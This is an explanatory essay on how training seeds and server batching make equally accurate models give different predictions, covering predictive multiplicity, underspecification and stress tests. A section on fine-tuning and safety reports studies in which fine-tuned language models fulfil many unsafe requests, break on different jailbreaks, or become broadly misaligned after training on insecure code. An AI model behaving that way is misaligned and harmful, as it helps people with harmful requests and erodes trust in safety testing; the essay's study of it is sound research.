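With k > 2 possible answers, Jordan proves only that the variance is at least e/(nk). Still, e/(2n) is a decent guide. Summers and Dinneen trained CIFAR-10 networks with an error rate of about 10%, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points. They measured 0.21 to 0.26.

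### How far the equality holds

Bhojanapalli and colleagues repeated their ten-run CIFAR-10 experiment on four other image collections, which lets us compare the two rates. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals. The last two columns give the disagreement rate separately for images that one run got right and images it got wrong.

| Collection | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Where one run was right | Where one run was wrong |
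|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| SVHN | 12.8% | 14.3% | 5.9% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| iNaturalist | 39.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 54.3% |

The networks' disagreement rate was very close to their error rate on the two CIFAR datasets, but about a third lower than it on ImageNet and iNaturalist. A company that used disagreement to estimate the error rate of its ImageNet model would get 15%, when the true rate is 24%.

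Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, raise a more general objection. They found that calibration gets worse where the runs disagree most, which is where an error estimate would be most useful. Checking whether the runs are calibrated on new data also requires the correct answers for that data, and with those you could measure the error directly. Disagreement between runs is a warning sign that is easy to measure, but it can't replace a test with known answers.

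Two runs that agree can both be wrong. On ImageNet, when one run was wrong, a second run gave the same wrong answer about 55% of the time.

Two runs can disagree because of a near-tie, in which a tiny shift in the probabilities changes the top answer. To check whether near-ties explain the disagreements, Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared all the probabilities that two runs assign to an image, and found substantial differences there too. A run's lead is the gap in probability between its top two answers. They also prove that two runs can give different answers only if the total difference between their probabilities is greater than the smaller of their two leads. Confident answers can still flip, but this takes a much bigger change than in a near-tie. If both runs have a lead of 40 percentage points, for example, their probabilities must differ by more than 40 points in total.

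### When some runs really are better

Jordan reports several situations in which the seed does affect quality, including short training. After 4 epochs, accuracy across seeds had a standard deviation of 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 points on the underlying distribution, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences in quality.

Unstable fine-tuning can also make average accuracy differ between runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. After correcting for noise, these fell to 0.21 and 2.08 points. Choosing the best 15% of the smaller model's runs on one set of examples improved accuracy on another set by only 0.09 points. Training several copies and keeping the best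 is worthwhile for the larger model.

The true variance can increase greatly with little change in the spread of test scores. When Jordan doubled the learning rate of the CIFAR-10 network from its best value, the standard deviation on the test rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance increased fivefold. The seed also matters more when the data differ from the training data. For the ImageNet networks, the estimated true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

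A team can't assume that its model is one of the stable cases. It can check by training several copies and comparing the variation in their scores with what the noise formula predicts.

### The view from a single case

About one run in three gets image 776 right. If the image were a patient's medical scan, the diagnosis would depend on which run the hospital had installed, even though all the runs are equally accurate on average.

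The average can stay steady even when individual answers change. In Jordan's formula, the noise comes entirely from images that some runs get right and others get wrong. There are many of these images, so in any one run, gains on some offset losses on others. The published figures imply a minimum number of them. For the 64-epoch networks, the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is about 211. Each image contributes at most 0.25, which happens when half the runs get it wrong, so the answers for at least 840 of the 10,000 images must have depended on the seed.

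Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, gave this problem a name and ways to measure it. Predictive multiplicity means that several models perform almost equally well and give conflicting predictions about the same individuals. They start from a baseline model, usually the most accurate one available, and consider every model of the same type that comes close to it:

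set of near-equally good models = all models with (error rate) ≤ (baseline's error rate) + ε

Here ε is a tolerance the analyst chooses, such as one percentage point. Researchers often call this set of models the Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Training with a new seed usually produces another member of the set, but the set can also contain models that no ordinary training run would find.

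Marx and colleagues define two measures:

- Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one model in the set.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the baseline were swapped for a single other model in the set.

In one example, 100 cases are split into four groups of 25, and each of four models gets a different group wrong, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two models disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. But every case gets conflicting answers from some pair of models, so the ambiguity is 100%.

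### How many people get conflicting answers?

Marx and colleagues applied their measures to data on COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people, and the prediction for 44% of people depended on the choice of model.

These often-quoted figures come from linear models, which are much simpler than deep networks. They are also worst cases, because Marx and colleagues used an optimization program to search for the competing models that conflicted most with the baseline. A company that retrains its model instead gets whichever one the training happens to produce.

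A less adversarial comparison found less disagreement. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built 78 alternative models, all simple scoring rules that add up points, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, even though the models weighted the same facts quite differently. Most disagreements involved people near the threshold between the two predictions. Singh and Castillo suggest that their additional requirements, such as not allowing progress in rehabilitation to raise a person's risk score, may have reduced disagreement.

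However, all 78 models agreed on only about 70% of people. The share of people with conflicting answers never falls as you add models, so 9% and 30% are both correct for the same set of models. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of models compared.

The most detailed evidence for deep networks comes from medical images. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on X-rays, ultrasound and three other kinds of image. The networks in each group of 50 started from the same pre-trained weights, except in the last layer, where each network had different random weights. The share of test images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

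The ultrasound figure comes from a very small dataset of 546 training images and 156 test images. Lockfisch and colleagues treat the networks in each group as equally valid because a statistical test detected no difference in their accuracies, with two exceptions among 1,000 networks. But with so few images, a test would miss even large differences. One ultrasound design averaged 84.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points between runs. The formula e/(2n) predicts only 2.2 points, so some of those runs may really have been better than others. In that case, part of the conflict isn't arbitrary, and a larger test would help the hospital choose a network.

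Better accuracy usually came with fewer conflicts. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger version of the same network, accuracy on retinal scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 runs agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, stability hardly changed.

Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, trained small neural networks on census, credit and mortgage data. Between 2% and 5% of cases received conflicting predictions. The figure was 10% to 14% for networks with an added technique for estimating uncertainty. The researchers suggest that small changes to these networks may be enough to push their predictions across the threshold between yes and no.

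Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that methods tuned only for accuracy and group fairness can also increase the number of conflicting predictions about individuals, even when they score well on both measures.

Models' risk scores can also differ when their yes-or-no answers agree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that switching to a single competing model with nearly the same performance could change risk estimates by at least 20 percentage points for 1.2% to 5.4% of people, depending on the dataset. The highest figure was for predictions of arrest.

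### Does an arbitrary decision wrong anyone?

Suppose a bank refuses a loan based on a model's output, and the applicant learns that another run of the same training recipe would have produced a model that approved it. The bank can explain why the application was borderline, but nothing about the applicant explains why the answer was no instead of yes, because the applicant is the same in both cases.

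Marx and colleagues think people in this position should have a say in which model is chosen and be able to contest its prediction. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients already have a right to consistent, evidence-based treatment and to informed consent, and that they can't meaningfully consent to a decision whose rationale changes unpredictably from one equally valid model to the next.

Lockfisch and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman, who argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not inherently a moral problem unless some other right requires a non-arbitrary one. A bank must set a cutoff for approving loans, and some nearly identical applicants will fall on opposite sides of it. Human judgement is also noisy, so replacing the model with a loan officer would not remove chance from the decision.

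Calibration strengthens this reply. If the runs are calibrated and 60% of them predict that a certain kind of borrower will repay, about 60% of such borrowers do repay. The runs disagree because the available information doesn't settle the question, at least for a model of that kind. No choice of seed will fix this, and no applicant has reason to prefer one seed to another before the seed is drawn.

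In hiring, some arbitrariness may be desirable. If every employer uses the same model, a person it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere, whereas different models give that person another chance. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of this research, therefore treats some arbitrariness in hiring as acceptable or even necessary, but regards it as a serious concern in other settings. The argument depends on employers using different models, so it gives little reason to accept arbitrariness where a person faces a single court or a single dominant platform.

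I find the unavoidability argument convincing only up to a point.

The uncertainty may be impossible to remove, but an institution still chooses how to treat the people affected by it. The institution could send them to a human reviewer or give them the benefit of the doubt, but only if it has trained more than one model and identified them.

Singh and Castillo tested the second option by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produced, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with ordinary scoring rules trained on the same data, the policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as risks from 43.0% to 27.8%. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%, although the tool now in use misses 84.3%. The policy suits criminal justice, where one kind of error clearly harms the individual, but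 it transfers badly to medicine, where a missed illness and an unnecessary treatment both harm the patient.

*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which examines employment under Canadian anti-discrimination law, notes that there has been little legal discussion of arbitrariness caused by multiple good models. Singh and Castillo point out that under EU law, a person who alleges discrimination must produce the initial evidence, which is difficult without access to the model or its alternatives.

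An arbitrary score does not always lead to an arbitrary decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Beside each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models were collections of decision trees, not deep networks, and differed in their training data rather than their seeds. They gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants.

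Among those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission from about 4.0% to 4.4%, a difference of 0.42 percentage points that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The margin of error extends to an increase of about one point, a quarter of these applicants' average chance of admission, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Still, the officers clearly did not just follow the score. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. A service that acts on a model's output automatically has no such check, so its choice of model directly determines the outcome.

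## Behaviour that the standard test does not reveal

So far, most test cases have come from the same source as the training examples. A deployed model also receives other inputs, such as scans from a new camera or sentences full of spelling mistakes. Two runs with the same score on the standard test can have very different scores on these.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training recipe underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. This causes trouble when the models differ in behaviour that users depend on but the held-out test doesn't cover. They studied this problem in models for photographs, medical images, text and hospital records.

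### Misleading data and missing information

A model can also fail on new data because its training data contained a misleading pattern. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink helped to predict the diagnosis in both the training and test photographs. Training for a high score therefore favours using the ink, whatever the network's seed, and all networks trained this way will do worse on patients whose lesions have no ink around them.

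In an underspecified problem, the data leave the question open. The simplest example in the study is a standard model of an epidemic:

change in infections per day = β × I × (S / N) − I / D

Here I is the number of people infected, S the number who can still catch the disease and N the whole population. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so S / N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of

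growth rate ≈ β − 1 / D

Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second 4.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for D. Some predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

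The two problems need different remedies. To stop a network from using the ink, an engineer has to change the data or accept a lower score on the standard test, where the ink is informative. If the problem is underspecification, the training recipe may already be able to produce a model that behaves well, and requiring that behaviour need not reduce accuracy. Retraining with new seeds helps to distinguish the two problems, because misleading data should affect every run in much the same way. Both can occur together, in which case every run does worse on the new cases but some do much worse than others.

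A mathematical result in the same study suggests why runs would have different weak spots. It concerns a simplified network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Two such networks with different random weights have the same error on ordinary inputs. But for any one network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error while hardly affecting a network with different random weights.

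### Stress tests

A stress test examines behaviour that the standard test does not cover. D'Amour and colleagues use several designs:

- A stratified test splits the ordinary test cases into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares the model's accuracy between them.
- A shifted test uses inputs that differ from the training data in a known way, such as blurred photographs.
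- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input, for example "man" to "woman", and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

They train several models with the same recipe, making only small changes between runs, usually just a new seed. They confirm that the models score about the same on the standard test, run the stress test on each, and make three checks.

1. **Size.** They compare the spread of stress-test scores with the spread on the standard test, or with the differences between models that are known to be different.
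2. **Unpredictability.** If the runs with slightly better standard scores also did better on the stress test, an engineer could simply keep the run with the best standard score. A rank correlation measures this. It is 1 when the two tests rank the runs identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.
3. **Systematic difference.** A small group of test cases gives scattered scores by luck. To see whether luck is enough, they shuffle the data at random many times, for instance by reassigning the group labels, and count how often the shuffled data show as much spread as the real data. That share is the p-value.

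### Photographs

D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 runs of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds, using the standard ImageNet photographs and copies artificially corrupted at the strongest level. They also tested 30 runs of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on a much bigger image collection. These runs shared the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning and in how the program drew the starting values of the new weights. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

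| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Luck can't explain the 2.4 points on pixelated images, because with 50,000 test images and independent errors, the noise formula from the previous section gives a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. Some runs really were better than others at recognising pixelated objects, but their standard scores were a poor guide to which ones. For all of the corruptions, the correlation with standard accuracy was so weak that the true value could be zero.

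ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and places. The spread of scores there was smaller, but still more than random errors would produce (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT). On the standard photographs, random errors were enough to explain the spread (p = 0.203 and 0.474), which agrees with Jordan's result that equally trained networks hardly differ in average accuracy. Standard scores somewhat predicted ObjectNet scores for BiT (rank correlation 0.47), but less so for ResNet-50 (0.22).

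Two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers for 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 24.5% of standard photographs of the same kinds of object. For BiT, a larger pre-trained network, the figures were 25.3% and 9.4%. BiT was more consistent overall, but the spread between its runs was wider than ResNet-50's on the contrast test. Pre-training and size therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. The BiT figures may also understate the variation, since no one repeated the pre-training.

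### Medical images

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random weights at the start of fine-tuning. The stress test used photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, as might happen when a clinic buys new equipment.

The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between runs on the new camera's 287 images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. Results from smaller samples tend to vary more, but a test that accounted for sample size still found a difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the runs were about equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in calibration on the new one,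 where the same predicted risk corresponded to different actual rates of disease depending on the run.

The results for skin disease are less convincing. Again there were ten runs, and the researchers split the test photographs by the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to sunlight. Accuracy within some groups varied more between runs than overall accuracy did, but most of this could be luck:

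| Skin type | Photographs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out. In four independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower is about 11% even if there is no real effect. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. It is a good reason to collect more photographs of type IV skin, but weak evidence that the seed affects which patients a network works well for.

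### Text

For text, they trained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, five times from scratch. They then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times, which gave 100 models for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To see how far a model relied on stereotypes, they computed a gap for each profession:

gap = similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

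A model without a gender association for doctors has a gap of about zero. The correlation between a model's gaps and the percentage of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, though all of them did the main task about equally well.

A second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across seeds, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while a similar measure of reliance on gender ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of model, so changing the seed affected this reliance about as much as changing the type of model. More accurate models were hardly more stereotyped (rank correlation 0.08), so a model doesn't need the stereotype to do the task well.

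Models fine-tuned from the same pre-training run tended to resemble each other in this respect, so some of the variation arises during pre-training and persists after fine-tuning.

On a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. The standard score predicted performance on sentences with spelling errors moderately well (rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.43) but was almost useless for predicting performance on most of the other stress tests. Scores on the stress tests also correlated weakly with each other, so a model that handles spelling errors well may still fail when a sentence contains an irrelevant phrase.

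### Hospital records

The last case was a model, developed using the records of 703,782 patients, that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests. Most patients have these routinely in the morning, but staff also test patients they are worried about at other times. A model can therefore learn from when staff order tests as well as from the patient's physical condition, and testing practices differ between hospitals.

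D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using five seeds for each of three network designs. They then tested them on records with the time of day shifted, and again on records that also had blood tests removed if the diagnosis didn't require them. Performance fell and varied more between versions. That variation reflects both seed and design, but the changes also had very different effects on two versions that differed only in their seeds. Risk estimates changed far more in one than in the other, and most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or different times than those that flipped in the other.

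In a preliminary follow-up, a model trained without time stamps did just as well on the standard test. This is a clear sign of underspecification rather than misleading data, because removing the questionable signal did not lower the score.

### Do larger language models converge?

BERT is small by current standards, and the results on photographs show that a larger pre-trained network can be more consistent. More recent studies repeat the pre-training of the kind of language model that now generates text.

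In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 pre-training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches. Average accuracy was consistent within each size, except in two of the largest models. The loss had jumped during training in both, so a team that watched the loss could have spotted them.

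Agreement on individual questions was only moderate. The researchers measured it by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa rose to about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

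Van der Wal and colleagues also found a large spread in scores for gender bias, but they suspect that small and poorly designed tests cause it. Such tests may also explain some of the BERT results. Testing the same models on new sentences would help to settle this, because a real difference in bias should appear there too.

The early peak in agreement makes more sense in light of Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and compared all the probabilities that two models, p and q, assign to the next token:

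divergence = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

This is zero when the probabilities are identical. It went through four phases:

1. For the first 16 steps or so, every model gives nearly equal probability to all tokens, so the models differ little.
2. Until about step 256 they learn how common each token is. This is the same for all of them, so they become more alike.
3. Until about step 2,000 they begin to use the preceding text, and each does so in its own way. They move apart even though every one of them is improving.
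4. After that they slowly become more alike again.

In the last phase, larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Even the larger models had at most 410 million weights. Models converged on common words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they finished further apart than they began. Users often ask about names, technical terms and other content words, so an average over all tokens makes the models look more alike than they would in use.

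Scale helps in another way when a skill is all or nothing. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the same family of models on continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some runs of the small models never learned to do this. All ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million did, though suddenly and at different times.

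*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar pattern with many more seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced the last layers of a trained language model with random weights and trained it again on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of a model with half a billion weights split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. A model three times as large scored roughly 25% or higher with every seed.

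When some training runs succeed and others fail, the average does not describe any actual run, and a larger model can improve it simply because fewer runs fail. This suggests that models of a given size may learn one skill reliably while learning a harder one still depends on luck, so consistency on today's tests is limited evidence about a skill that a model has only just begun to acquire. But the experiment retrained only part of a finished model from scratch, so the exact sizes at which failures disappear may differ in full pre-training.

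At several billion weights, benchmark averages vary very little between training seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model with three seeds, and the averages were 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained a model with 7 billion weights ten times, changing only the starting weights. On HellaSwag, a set of about 10,000 questions about how a passage continues, the finished models averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard deviation was 1.75 points, but with so few problems, chance alone could produce that much variation.

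Luck doesn't explain all the variation in their results. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 0.87 points over the course of training. If errors were independent, it would be at most about 0.55 on a test of that length. Some seeds therefore seem to have been better at these tasks, at least for part of the training. The difference is too small for most users to notice, but a benchmark average can't show whether the ten models make the same mistakes.

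### Fine-tuning and safety

Fine-tuning is much cheaper to repeat than pre-training, so there is more evidence about seeds at this stage.

The seed can strongly affect one behaviour without changing another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a Qwen model that reasons in Greek and was fine-tuned with three seeds. Accuracy differed by 7.7 points between the best and worst seed. All three runs reasoned entirely in Greek, and the length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, so a program that reads the answer from that line would fail far more often with one run than with another.

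Safety behaviour also varies with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination of model and data. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case, but the size of the effect depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

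This gap is sometimes hard to attribute to the seed alone. Fraser and colleagues report it after discussing tests at a temperature of 0.7, where random token choices also add variation. With 440 requests, that variation has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so the highest and lowest of five scores would typically differ by less than 5 points. The seed probably contributed, but this is the largest gap among many comparisons, and the largest of many gaps tends to be partly due to chance.

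The evidence from very large models comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, here writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each of 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Another language model scored the answers to 240 unrelated prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code versions scored than the secure-code versions, for the five models with a significant effect on at least one seed.

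| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent in the top two models and inconsistent in the other three. This division overstates how much the seed mattered. Every figure is positive, and two results don't necessarily differ just because only one is significant. The largest gap between seeds, 1.36 points, is in DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models where they call the effect consistent. Still, a team that tested Llama-3.1-70B with only the first seed would have found no significant effect.

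The seed also affected when the problem appeared. Qwen3-235B showed no significant effect through step 24 of 40 with one seed, but this held only through step 12 with the other. Stopping training at a step that was safe in one run may therefore be too late in another.

Repeating the fine-tuning does not test the effect of what the model inherited from pre-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 human-like errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 11 billion weights, on each other's instruction data, using three seeds. The errors varied somewhat with the seed, but their pattern depended mostly on which pre-trained model was used. The two models also differed in design and pre-training data, so this comparison can't show the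 effect of changing only the pre-training seed.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied the pre-training seed in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Across 150 small safety-trained models, they found that the particular pre-training run affected which harmful requests a model failed to refuse more than the pre-training data did.

Inherited differences can also stay hidden until later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares branches of a single pre-training run that differed only in the last stretch of training text. After fine-tuning on example answers, their refusal behaviour was statistically indistinguishable. After all of them received the same further training on pairs of better and worse answers, most of the branches became distinguishable. The cause was different data, not a different seed, but the result is still a reason not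 to test for safety only once, before the final stage of training.

### Guarantees against small changes

In safety-critical work, engineers may want a proof as well as a test. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input, such as noise from a sensor, can alter the network's answer. For an image x and a limit ε, it has to show that

answer(x′) = answer(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

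Certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which the verifier succeeds. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. At ε = 0.007, certified robustness on 100 images averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

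Some of this large spread comes from the choice of ε. The average fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so in that range a network that tolerates slightly larger changes than another will pass the test on many more images. The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per image, so a low score can mean that a network is hard to analyse rather than fragile.

But the differences between the digit networks were real. When Le and Cao split the images in half, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. Jordan found the opposite for ordinary accuracy.

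The results differed for a second set of networks, which detect frost in photographs of Mars. Their certified robustness had a standard deviation of 11.8 points at one value of ε, but only 4.9 to 6.3 points at the other five. With 100 images, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, so most of these figures show little real difference between seeds. The correlation between halves was also much weaker, as low as 0.31.

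Le and Cao looked at 11 papers that propose ways to improve certified robustness. The largest gains were between 2 and 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The spread in the digit experiment makes a gain of a few points from a single run hard to interpret. It doesn't prove that the gains in these papers are luck, because the digit experiment used different networks and training methods.

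### Models of commercial size

The ten 7-billion-weight runs appear to be the largest published comparison of complete pre-training runs that differ only in their seeds. Chang and colleagues estimate that each run took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours, or 20 months on a single chip. The computation needed rises steeply with model size, and the strongest open models have hundreds of billions of weights.

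The published evidence on models that large is mostly about fine-tuning, and there is little even of that. Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds, and a standard deviation estimated from two runs has a relative error of about 70%. The trend in the smaller models gives some reason to expect larger ones to fail less often at basic skills and to have steadier average scores. It is much weaker evidence about rare words, unusual inputs or refusals, where differences persisted in models whose averages agreed. Customers can't get the missing evidence by fine-tuning a commercial model several times, because every copy comes from the same pre-training run.

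## Why one model can answer the same request differently

The comparisons so far involved at least two trained networks. A single network with fixed weights can also give two users different answers to the same question. Some of this variation is deliberate, and the rest comes from how servers share hardware among users.

### Deliberate randomness

At temperatures above zero, the software picks tokens at random, but Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that even these picks can repeat exactly. The text depends on only two things:

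text = decoder(probabilities, state of the random number generator)

An engineer who fixes both the probabilities and the random numbers gets the same text every time. Customers of a commercial service can fix the random numbers at most. According to Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values*, even with a fixed seed, repeating a response is a "best effort" and isn't guaranteed. If the weights and random numbers haven't changed, any remaining variation must come from the probabilities. This is easiest to see at a temperature of zero, which removes the random picks.

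### Eighty accounts of Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the language model Qwen3-235B at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 replies gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

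Pham and colleagues found that during training, a GPU does thousands of calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they arrive. This is also a common explanation for why a deployed model's answers vary, but Thinking Machines rejects it. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times and gave exactly the same result every time.

Generating text rarely requires a chip to add numbers in the order they arrive. In a large batch, each processor can do a whole sum alone. If several processors must share a sum, the software can combine their parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. The main exception is a training step that computes the corrections to the weights, and a server never runs it.

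A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore give the same answers. But users control only their own requests, and other users' requests also affect the arithmetic.

### One request on a busy server

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a server handles a request. The server first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates one token per step (decode). GPUs work most efficiently on many requests at once, so the server runs requests in batches. It admits new requests and drops finished ones between steps, so a request might share one step with five others and a later step with thirty.

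The size of the batch affects how kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic on the chip, divide up their sums. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a chip with two processors has to add four numbers for each request. If there is only one request, the kernel splits the sum so that neither processor is idle:

(a + b) + (c + d)

If there are four requests, both processors have enough to do, and each handles complete sums:

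((a + b) + c) + d

Suppose a is 100 and the other three numbers are each 0.4, in the toy format that keeps three digits. In the lower sum, the chip rounds 100.4 to 100 after every addition, so the result is 100. In the upper sum, the chip first adds c and d to get 0.8. Adding 0.8 to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

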